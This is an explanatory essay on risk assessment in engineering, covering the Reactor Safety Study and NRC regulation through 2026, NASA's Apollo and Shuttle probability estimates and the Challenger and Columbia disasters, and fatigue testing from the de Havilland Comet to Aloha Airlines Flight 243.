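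The executive summary attracted the most criticism. It grew out of a section, requested by Commissioner James Ramey, that compared reactors with everyday dangers such as air travel. Rasmussen's accident probabilities were highly uncertain, unlike the risk of air crashes, which statisticians can measure from a long record. AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray made a similar comparison when she told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker.

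### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings and told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In September 1978 they praised the use of fault trees and recommended the method to regulators. But they concluded that the team had badly understated its uncertainties, assumed that evacuations would go unrealistically well, and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the reviewers called some of the study's calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones".

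In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, called the study's peer review inadequate and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. It continued to support the main report, but newspapers presented the decision as a rejection of the whole study, and NRC staff became wary of using probabilistic risk assessment.

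On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat. An unauthorised maintenance procedure prevented the backup pumps from supplying water. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve as it would through a small broken pipe. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and more than half of the core melted.

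Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, above the large pipe break, and had predicted that containment would hold after severe core damage. It had not foreseen the exact sequence. The most similar plant it studied, Surry, came from a different manufacturer, and the team's analysis of Surry included no case in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of weaknesses much more than its probability estimate of one in 17,000, because a core had melted so early in the industry's history.

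Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. The NRC set up an office to collect reports of precursors, which are events that contain part of the sequence leading to a serious accident. It also paid for research on human error, fires and earthquakes. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing PRA as important for licensing reviews and for setting research priorities.

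### Ranking weaknesses and predicting frequencies

PRA is better at ranking a plant's weaknesses than at predicting how often accidents will happen. In the pump example, if the pipe breaks once in 100 years, the calculated accident frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, but separate switchboards are still a better investment than a third pump because the error affects both options equally. The ranking can also be wrong, because it depends on the share of pump failures caused by the switchboard, which is one of the hardest numbers to estimate. If that share were only one in 1,000, the third pump would be the better choice.

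The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of safety improvements at operating plants, gives the best evidence that ranking is useful. When American utilities searched their own plants for weaknesses after 1985, risk assessment led them to choose more than 500 upgrades, including better procedures, replacement parts and extra diesel generators. In a later review of dangers such as earthquakes and fires, over 90% of operators proposed improvements. Most utilities didn't quantify the benefit of the earlier upgrades, but those that did reported a lower risk of core damage. They measured the gain with the same method that had suggested the upgrades, so their results aren't independent confirmation. But an extra diesel generator is useful even if the calculated probabilities are wrong.

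Omitting an accident sequence can distort the calculated frequency of core damage far more than a poor estimate of pump failures. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood disables both pumps and every other means of cooling the core, and that the analysts overlook it. The true frequency of core damage is then at least 10⁻⁴ per year, a hundred times the calculated 10⁻⁶. Better data on pumps would not reveal the mistake. Omitting a sequence can only make the total too low, so a calculated frequency is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

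Low estimates of accident probability also appeal to people who want to win a dispute about nuclear safety. One AEC manager hoped that Rasmussen's study would "bury" the Brookhaven report. According to Bartel, an industry research programme concluded in 1984 that severe accidents were extremely unlikely, as part of an effort to prevent new rules on them.

Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee and later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The first claim is hard to reconcile with his own committee's criticism of how the team treated fires and earthquakes. A study of five plants that the NRC published in 1990, using 15 more years of data, reached similar results with somewhat lower risks. But agreement between two calculations is weaker evidence than agreement between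 a calculation and a record of accidents, and both calculations could share the same omission.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) looks better when compared with the alternative, in which engineers choose design-basis accidents by judgement. They can overlook a flood just as easily, and they usually write down fewer of their assumptions. The Lewis committee could criticise Rasmussen's evacuation model because his team had documented it.

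### Risk-informed regulation up to 2026

The NRC adopted PRA slowly and used it to supplement its older rules, an approach called risk-informed regulation. In a 1995 policy statement, it supported wider use of PRA only as far as the methods and data justified. In 1998 it issued guidance on using PRA to evaluate proposed changes to a plant's licence. Since 1999 it has used risk estimates to decide how strongly to respond to most problems at operating plants.

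A plant's operators might want to know whether they can safely take a pump out of service for repairs. In the example with the shared switchboard, this raises the accident rate from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year while the repair lasts. A week at the higher rate carries a risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a fifth of the usual risk for a year. The operators can weigh that against the benefit of repairing the pump.

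Licensing of new reactors changed less. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, remained prescriptive and centred on water-cooled reactors. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write an alternative, and the resulting optional rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants using it must assess risk systematically, with PRA, other methods or a combination, but they no longer have to meet the single-failure criterion. The NRC's *Part 53* summary says this is because the criterion does not explicitly account for how much a component matters to overall risk. The NRC relies instead on risk evaluation, defence in depth and monitoring.

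Part 53 therefore lets a designer replace a fixed assumption with a calculation, which will rest on less evidence for a new type of reactor. American reactors had accumulated almost 4,000 years of operation by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). But today's fleet is water-cooled, so its record is much weaker evidence of how often parts will fail in a gas-cooled plant.

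In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones. On 1 July 2026 the NRC published a 553-page proposal covering rules from siting to decommissioning. In September it proposed further changes, including earthquake requirements that vary with risk, as Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The NRC appears not to have finalised the July proposal by late November, when the 18 months ran out.

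The NRC did finalise some narrower rules, including one in October 2026 that let companies support commercial licence applications with tests and analyses from reactors built under Energy Department or military demonstration programmes. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, opponents feared that this could bypass independent civilian review, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC answered that it would still review each application independently and that safety requirements had not changed. In November it set stricter hearing deadlines, which the National Law Review describes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

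The NRC also moved to restrict the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviews required by law and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer regularly review the agency's safety research. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

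Calculated probabilities need this kind of outside scrutiny. Consultants to the advisory committee helped discredit General Electric's estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a panel from outside the NRC exposed the overconfidence of the Reactor Safety Study. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the new limits, and the committee would still review novel designs. But the NRC's own reviewers are under strain. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

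In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a Texas plant with four gas-cooled reactors. *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* (Kovaleski) reports that the review took 18 months and was the agency's first of such a reactor under the risk-informed method that preceded Part 53. Like the Fermi reactor's 1956 permit, the Long Mott permit covers only construction, and the company will need a separate licence before it can load fuel.

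## Probability estimates at NASA from Apollo to the Shuttle

NASA gave up trying to calculate accident probabilities while nuclear engineers were learning to do so. It relied mainly on engineering judgement to send astronauts to the Moon and to build the Space Shuttle. It resumed calculating probabilities only after the Shuttle Challenger accident killed all seven crew members in 1986.

### The rejected Apollo estimate

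During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the estimate was "less than 5 percent". Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer, recalled that the agency's administrator feared the numbers could do "irreparable harm" if they became public, and ended the effort.

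The exact figure depends on Cohen's memory, and NASA's guide to risk assessment begins the story with "legend has it". But a presentation by NASA (2018) confirms that the agency tried the method on Apollo, believed the estimated risk was too high and abandoned it until after Challenger. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, quotes another pessimistic forecast, that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. With three-person crews, that is one success in eleven flights, or about 9%.

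The 5% figure was far too low for the Apollo missions that flew. Astronauts landed on six of seven attempts, and the crew of the other mission, Apollo 13, returned alive. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven would be about one in ten million. The estimate may have been more accurate for an earlier design, because engineers changed the spacecraft extensively after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in January 1967.

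Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, held that tests give only "a snapshot under particular conditions" and that engineers should therefore build confidence through careful design.

### What NASA used instead

NASA's main tool was failure modes and effects analysis. An engineer lists the ways a single part can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and works out the worst effect of each failure on the rest of the vehicle. On the Shuttle, a part was Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, Criticality 2 if its failure could end the mission, and Criticality 3 otherwise. The letter R marked a part with a backup.

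Parts that could cause such losses and did not meet the design rules went on a critical items list. NASA policy forbade flying with them unless managers signed a waiver for each one, based on a written reason for keeping it. In the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), a committee of outside engineers audited this process and found that the written reasons mostly justified the existing design, with little effort to find ways of eliminating the failure.

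NASA also relied on redundancy and on testing in stages. Four identical computers flew the Shuttle and compared results, so that three could outvote a faulty one, and a fifth, independent computer could return the vehicle to Earth if the others failed. In Apollo, NASA flew the Saturn V rocket twice without a crew. Astronauts then tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, flew it around the Moon, tested the lunar module in Earth orbit and rehearsed the descent near the Moon before anyone landed. The Shuttle had no such sequence in orbit, because it carried astronauts from its first launch.

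Failure modes and effects analysis identifies how bad a failure would be, but doesn't add up the probabilities of all the failures. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 parts that could each destroy it, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight. Each of the 1,000 waivers concerns a tiny risk, but together the parts would destroy the vehicle on about one flight in 100. A probabilistic assessment would show that total and which parts contributed most to it.

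The method also examines one failure at a time. NASA used hazard analyses to look for dangers from crew mistakes, the environment and interactions between parts, and it searched once, in 1978, for multiple and cascading failures. But IEEE Spectrum reports that, according to the audit, engineers went years without revising some hazard analyses of high-risk systems, even after design changes or dangerous failures.

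### The Shuttle estimates before 1986

NASA still had to produce some probability estimates because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, from a Shuttle, and a presidential directive required a safety review before any launch of nuclear material. The physicist Richard Feynman collected further estimates from engineers and managers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident.

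| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Company, for NASA (1979–1982) | Loss of a Shuttle during launch | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Booster failure rates chosen by a supervising committee |
| Teledyne Energy Systems, for the Air Force (1983) | Failure of the solid-fuel boosters | About 1 in 100 | Launch records of earlier solid-fuel rockets |
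| NASA's Johnson Space Center (1985) | Fracture of a booster case or joint | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement |
| Louis Ullian, range safety officer | Failure of one mature solid-fuel rocket | About 1 in 50, perhaps just under 1 in 100 with special care | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, adjusted for early design errors |
| Working engineers, as reported by Feynman | Loss of vehicle and crew | Roughly 1 in 100 | Engineering judgement |
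| NASA management, as reported by Feynman | Loss of vehicle and crew | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement |

The Wiggins analysts found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The supervising committee decided that these motors were out of date and told the analysts to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Teledyne's analysts complained that the committee had disregarded the data with "no quantitative justification at all". *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* gives the 1983 study's estimate as about 1 in 35 for loss of the crew. This may be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each booster, because two such boosters already give a risk of about 1 in 50.

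The committee's point about old motors was reasonable. Over the whole programme, the Shuttle flew 135 times with two boosters and lost one vehicle to a booster failure. That is a rate of 1 in 270 per booster, which a redesign after the accident helped to lower. The launch records therefore somewhat overstated the boosters' risk, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 understated it by a much larger factor.

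Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also asked why the engineers' judgement differed from the managers' by a factor of a thousand if engineering judgement was a substitute for statistics. Testimony that Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, gave to Congress five weeks after the accident may explain part of the difference. According to IEEE Spectrum, he put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and added, "that is our design objective". A design objective is a level of risk that engineers hope to achieve, not evidence that they have achieved it.

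NASA officials said they lacked the data for a statistical estimate. This was partly because they had decided early on not to use probabilities and so hadn't kept the necessary records, such as how long each component had run. But Feynman made a rough estimate for the main engines from the data available. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. If one more surprise occurred in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 500 missions of 500 seconds each, the risk would be 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA management put the engine risk at 1 in 100,000.

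### Challenger as a failure of evidence

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The secondary ring was supposed to hold if the primary failed, but the joint opened further under pressure than its designers had intended. In December 1982 NASA stopped treating the secondary ring as a dependable backup and reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. In March 1983 it signed a waiver and continued flying the Shuttle.

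NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after almost every launch, so its engineers could see the damage. In the *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, Johnson (2012) lists gas-seal problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, including all of the last ten.

Officials took the Shuttle's successful flights as evidence that damage to its O-rings was tolerable. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. He compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam under its normal load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up, because its beams were not meant to crack.

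NASA also predicted erosion with a formula that analysts had fitted to earlier measurements, but some measurements were twice the predicted value. A prediction of one-third of the radius could therefore mean actual erosion of two-thirds, even if conditions were no worse than before. Nobody understood the conditions well enough to guarantee that they would not be worse.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a launch temperature near freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Managers replied that O-rings had also suffered damage on a warm day. Considered alone, the flights with damage to this type of joint ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear relationship between temperature and damage.

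The link between cold and damage is clearer when the flights without damage are included. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted damage on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, and on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Even the complete data could not have shown what would happen near freezing, because no Shuttle had flown in such cold, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait.

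A launch review normally required the contractor to show that the vehicle was ready to fly. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection to launching. The next morning hot gas burned through both O-rings in a joint of the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

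### Competing explanations

The presidential commission, chaired by William Rogers, blamed a flawed decision process. In its account, managers under pressure to launch kept safety problems from reaching senior officials and set aside launch restrictions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed, writing that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster". As Jones summarises her work, she too suspected misconduct at first, but found that many of the apparent violations were within NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, came from a formal risk assessment.

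Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see an unexpected result, investigate it and judge it acceptable. After the vehicle returns safely, a similar result on the next flight seems normal, and engineers can justify a slightly worse one by extending the earlier argument a little, so no single decision looks reckless.

Feynman described much the same drift but was less charitable about motives. He thought managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding, or might have sincerely believed their figures because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He found a similar decline in standards for the main engines. NASA originally certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time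 at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure.

Jones thinks that all these accounts put too much weight on how the launch was managed. He argues that the Shuttle's design was too dangerous, with the crew beside the rockets and no means of escape, and that NASA chose it because it had stopped analysing risk during Apollo. His argument overstates the effect of dropping the calculations. The 1983 Air Force study was available before the accident, but NASA's managers preferred their own estimate.

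### Columbia and the return of calculation

After the accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a safety office that reported directly to the administrator. The National Research Council committee recommended adding quantitative measures of risk to the existing qualitative methods. An appendix from the National Academies said analysts should treat the Shuttle's unknown risk by imagining many thousands of launches, asking what fraction would end in the loss of the vehicle, and drawing a curve showing how probable each possible fraction was. A decision-maker could then see from the curve the uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

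A study completed for NASA in December 1988 put the risk of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. In 1995 NASA produced its first in-house probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle. It covered ascent, re-entry and landing, but included only the propulsion elements and three systems of the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew). Its estimate was 1 in 131. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234.

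The risk was rising at about that time. To comply with a regulation, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues report that, according to a later reconstruction, this raised the probability of losing a crew by about 80%. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam punctured the leading edge of Columbia's left wing during launch. Hot gas entered the wing as the orbiter returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

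Foam had struck orbiters on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the strikes much as they had accepted eroded O-rings. NASA had not adequately validated its models of foam damage across the range of flight conditions. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same organisational failure as in the 1986 Challenger accident. This supports Vaughan's account, because NASA had changed its managers and its organisation in the meantime. However, Vaughan contributed to the board's report, so its agreement with her was not independent. Johnson notes that NASA's safety funding swung sharply with accidents and periods of success. Full assessments made between 2003 and 2010 put the risk between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

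### The risk in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of operation, to the Shuttle as it had been on earlier flights, and estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011) quotes a newspaper account of a NASA safety study from the same year that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. By the final flights, the risk had fallen to about 1 in 90.

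If the model's figures for the early flights are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without losing a crew. Either NASA was lucky or the model somewhat overstates the early danger.

Hamlin found that the risk of flying the Shuttle barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. The risk fell after each of the two accidents, which made those causes obvious. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

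Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed probabilistic assessment would have shown just before Challenger's last flight. They excluded knowledge gained from the two accidents and concluded that the calculated risk would have been about a fifth of the true risk. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. Even this underestimate is 2,000 times the risk that managers claimed, and it might have made them reconsider sending Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher.

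### Apollo's success and later crewed flights

Apollo's success is weaker evidence for NASA's qualitative approach than it appears. No one died in flight on its 11 crewed missions, but NASA would have had a 31% chance of that record even if each mission had carried a 1 in 10 risk of losing the crew. On Apollo 13, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon and nearly killed the crew.

Apollo also had advantages that the Shuttle lacked, including far more funding, step-by-step test flights and a rocket that could pull the capsule away during a failed launch. Jones argues that Apollo's engineers took great care because they knew how dangerous the missions were. NASA used similar methods on the Shuttle with less money and more confidence, and lost a crew on the 25th flight.

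Good safety work doesn't always need a probability. Feynman thought the checking of the Shuttle's flight software was of the highest quality, and it didn't depend on calculating the chance of a crash. A separate group looked for faults in the programs, and everyone treated any error found at that stage as serious. The booster managers had equally clear warnings from eroded O-rings, and a probability estimate would have helped only if they had been willing to act on it.

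NASA now compares the calculated probability of losing a crew with a numerical limit. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish a safety threshold, the highest risk NASA will tolerate when a system first carries people, from a safety goal for the mature system. Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, uses the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule, which has an escape rocket like Apollo's. In 2014 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that these vehicles could be significantly riskier than "advertised", especially on early flights, and called for a healthy margin between the calculated risk and the limit. Before Challenger, hidden dangers apparently made the Shuttle five times as risky as analysts would have calculated. If the same were true of a new vehicle, its calculated risk would have to be no higher than 1 in 500 to meet a limit of 1 in 100.

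## Laboratory tests and the first jet airliners

Apollo's head of reliability distrusted tests, but the designers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, relied on them more than on calculation. They tested its cabin under heavier loads than any regulator required. Two Comets still broke up in flight in 1954, and investigators worked out much of why the tests had misled the designers.

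### A light cabin at twice the usual height

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955) is the report of the British Court of Inquiry into the two accidents. It explains that a jet could carry a paying load far enough only if it cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and had a very light structure. The air at that height is too thin to breathe, so the Comet had a pressurised cabin. Its working pressure, the difference between the pressure inside and outside, reached 8¼ pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than in other airliners. The cabin's thin aluminium skin stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent.

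Metal can break under a repeated load much smaller than the steady load it could carry, a weakness known as fatigue. The higher the stress, the fewer loadings it takes to break the metal. Steel can bear small repeated loads indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally cannot.

The rules for cabins mainly concerned static strength, the ability to withstand a single steady load. A cabin had to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ times its working pressure and be designed to withstand twice its working pressure. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a British rule of 1948 also required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", but no rule required a fatigue test of a pressurised cabin. Engineers were already testing wings for fatigue, because turbulence had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly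 early, but they did not realise until about mid-1952 that cabins needed similar precautions.

### De Havilland's tests

De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½ times the working pressure. It built two test sections, one from the front of the cabin and one from the centre, and tested them to twice the working pressure. It loaded the front section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin which survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, agreed.

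In June 1953, a year after the Comet entered service, the Board proposed that manufacturers load a cabin 15,000 times to more than its working pressure. The extra pressure was meant to allow for differences between cabins. De Havilland loaded the front section it had already used for the strength tests about 16,000 more times, but only to the working pressure. In September, after some 18,000 loadings in all, the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company considered the margin ample because it wanted the Comet to last for 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800 with the cabin pressurised.

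Testing one specimen could not justify that much confidence. The Court's technical advisers said that when stress is high, one structure can survive at least nine times as many loadings as another that is supposedly identical. If de Havilland's section was the strongest of its kind, the weakest Comet might last only 2,000 flights (18,000 ÷ 9), a fifth of the target.

### Two accidents and a return to flight

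On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its fuselage had passed a test at 1⅓ times the working pressure. A cabin can pass such a test while fatigue is developing, because the test shows only that no crack is yet long enough to be fatal.

British Overseas Airways Corporation suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Board listed possible causes, including fire, faulty controls, vibration of the control surfaces and defective window panels. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because gusts load a wing many times during a flight while pressurisation loads the cabin only once. De Havilland's engineers thought the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin.

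The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Its many modifications included steel plates to contain a broken turbine blade, although no blade had ever failed in that type of engine. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the aviation minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory board admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the accident, but recommended that the Comet return to normal service. Flights resumed on 23 March.

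Sixteen days later, on 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. It had made 900 pressurised flights, and its fuselage had passed the same pressure test in February. The airline grounded its Comets again, and the government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness.

The Court blamed nobody for the return to flight, noting that airlines and regulators did not normally ground every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident. But the committee could protect passengers only against the causes it suspected, and de Havilland's test had led its engineers to stop suspecting the actual cause.

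### The water tank at Farnborough

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, took over the investigation. Its director, Arnold Hall, ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. Engineers took a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights and submerged its cabin in a large tank of water. They filled the cabin with water too, then pumped more in to raise the pressure. A failure under air pressure would have been like the explosion of a 500-pound bomb and would probably have destroyed the evidence of where it began. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin filled with it releases much less energy when it bursts.

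For each simulated flight, the engineers pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings as gusts would. About every 1,000 flights, they also raised the pressure to 1⅓ times the working level. The cabin burst from the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought the aircraft's total to 3,060. The test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, so Percy Walker, the laboratory's head of structures, suggested that this total might correspond to about 2,500 flights in service.

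The engineers repaired the cabin and attached strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, near the corners of its windows. They estimated from the readings that the stress at the edge of the skin was 43,000 psi, about two-thirds of what would break the metal in a single loading. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest.

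Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes, though he could suggest no other cause. If a typical cabin lasted about 3,000 flights, it seemed improbable that two would fail after about 1,000. Walker found the results unsurprising, because the longest of the three cabin lives was just over three times the shortest, well within the usual range of nine to one.

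The strongest evidence about the Elba crash was a piece of the cabin roof, recovered by an Italian fishing boat, that contained two windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window, and the Court concluded that the break had probably started there. At Naples the water was too deep for investigators to recover much wreckage, so the Court said only that the cause might have been the same.

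### Why the test section lasted so long

De Havilland's test section survived about six times as many loadings as the cabin in the tank, and 20 times as many as the Comet lost near Naples. Normal variation between cabins could hardly explain such a difference. Hall suggested that the earlier strength tests had made the section more resistant to fatigue.

Hall estimated that the metal at a window corner carried about 43,000 psi at the working pressure. Doubling the pressure should double the stress to 86,000 psi, but the metal breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland doubted the estimate because its own test section had survived twice the working pressure. The section could survive because aluminium alloy yields gradually. As the stress rises, the metal at the corner stretches permanently and the surrounding skin takes more of the load. When the pressure drops, the skin springs back and squeezes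 the stretched metal. The next time the cabin reaches its working pressure, part of the pull at the corner only cancels this squeeze, so the peak stress is lower and fatigue takes longer to develop.

The cabin in the Farnborough tank had never been above 1⅓ times its working pressure. De Havilland had twice taken its test section to double the working pressure, and had taken it above the working pressure many other times. These tests, meant to prove the cabin's strength, had made the section a poor stand-in for the aircraft that carried passengers.

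The FAA treats this effect, which it calls cold-working, as the main reason for the section's long life, but the Court called it "a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof of it. De Havilland had also closed the open end of the section with a stiff bulkhead fairly near the windows, and the Court's advisers could not tell whether this made the section stronger or weaker.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, testified that he had known the earlier loading might prolong the test section's life. He had thought 18,000 loadings so far exceeded the Comet's needs that this effect did not matter. The Court found his view reasonable given what engineers knew then, but Harper had no measurement of the effect's size, and a fresh test section would have avoided the problem.

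### From safe life to damage tolerance

In November 1954, while the Court was still hearing evidence, the government's counsel told it that the Air Registration Board would require tests on at least two airframes of each new type, one for static strength and one for fatigue. In 1956 a revised British rule specified a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. De Havilland planned thicker skin and stronger windows, and a new version, the Comet 4, entered airline service in 1958.

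The original Comet was a safe-life design. Its engineers estimated how many flights the structure could safely make before it needed major repairs or replacement. If they overestimated, nothing in the design would prevent a disaster. Boeing and other manufacturers adopted fail-safe design, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks, and barriers in the structure stop or divert a growing crack. Safety then depended less on predicting exactly when a part would fail, but someone still had to find the broken part before the ones around it failed too.

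Some engineers doubted fail-safe design early on. According to an FAA presentation (2011), British regulators set operating limits for some fail-safe aircraft in the early 1970s, including 60,000 flight hours for the Boeing 707. In 1976 a Hawker Siddeley 748, another fail-safe design, lost a wing. On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft flown by the British airline Dan-Air crashed while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, after losing its right horizontal stabiliser, one of the two small wings at the tail.

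A fatigue crack had broken the upper part of a beam in the stabiliser, and the rest of the beam could not carry the load. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* explains that Boeing's changes to increase the stabiliser's static strength had also raised the fatigue loads. As with the Comet, measures to make a structure stronger under a steady load had made it harder to tell how long it would last. The Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* adds that nobody had tested this version of the stabiliser for fatigue before regulators certified it. Inspectors would probably have noticed a complete break in the beam's upper part, but the prescribed inspections were not good enough to find a partial crack, so the backup part might fail before anybody knew that the main part had broken.

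In 1978 the FAA adopted damage-tolerance rules for new designs. Engineers now assume that a structure contains cracks, calculate how fast they will grow and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. If inspectors can first detect a crack after 20,000 flights and it becomes dangerous after 30,000, inspections every 5,000 flights give them at least two chances to find it. The calculation still depends on knowing where cracks will start and how they will spread.

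### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The other 94 people on board, eight of them seriously injured, survived when the pilots landed on Maui. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the aircraft had made almost 90,000 take-offs in 19 years because its routes were so short.

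Glue and rivets held the overlapping panels of the fuselage together. When the glue failed, the rivets had to carry more of the load. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, the likely cause of the accident was that many small fatigue cracks at neighbouring fastener holes had joined up. A fail-safe fuselage can stop one crack if the metal ahead of it is sound. Here the metal ahead was cracked too, a condition engineers call widespread fatigue damage, so the damage could spread much further than it would in a test with a single crack.

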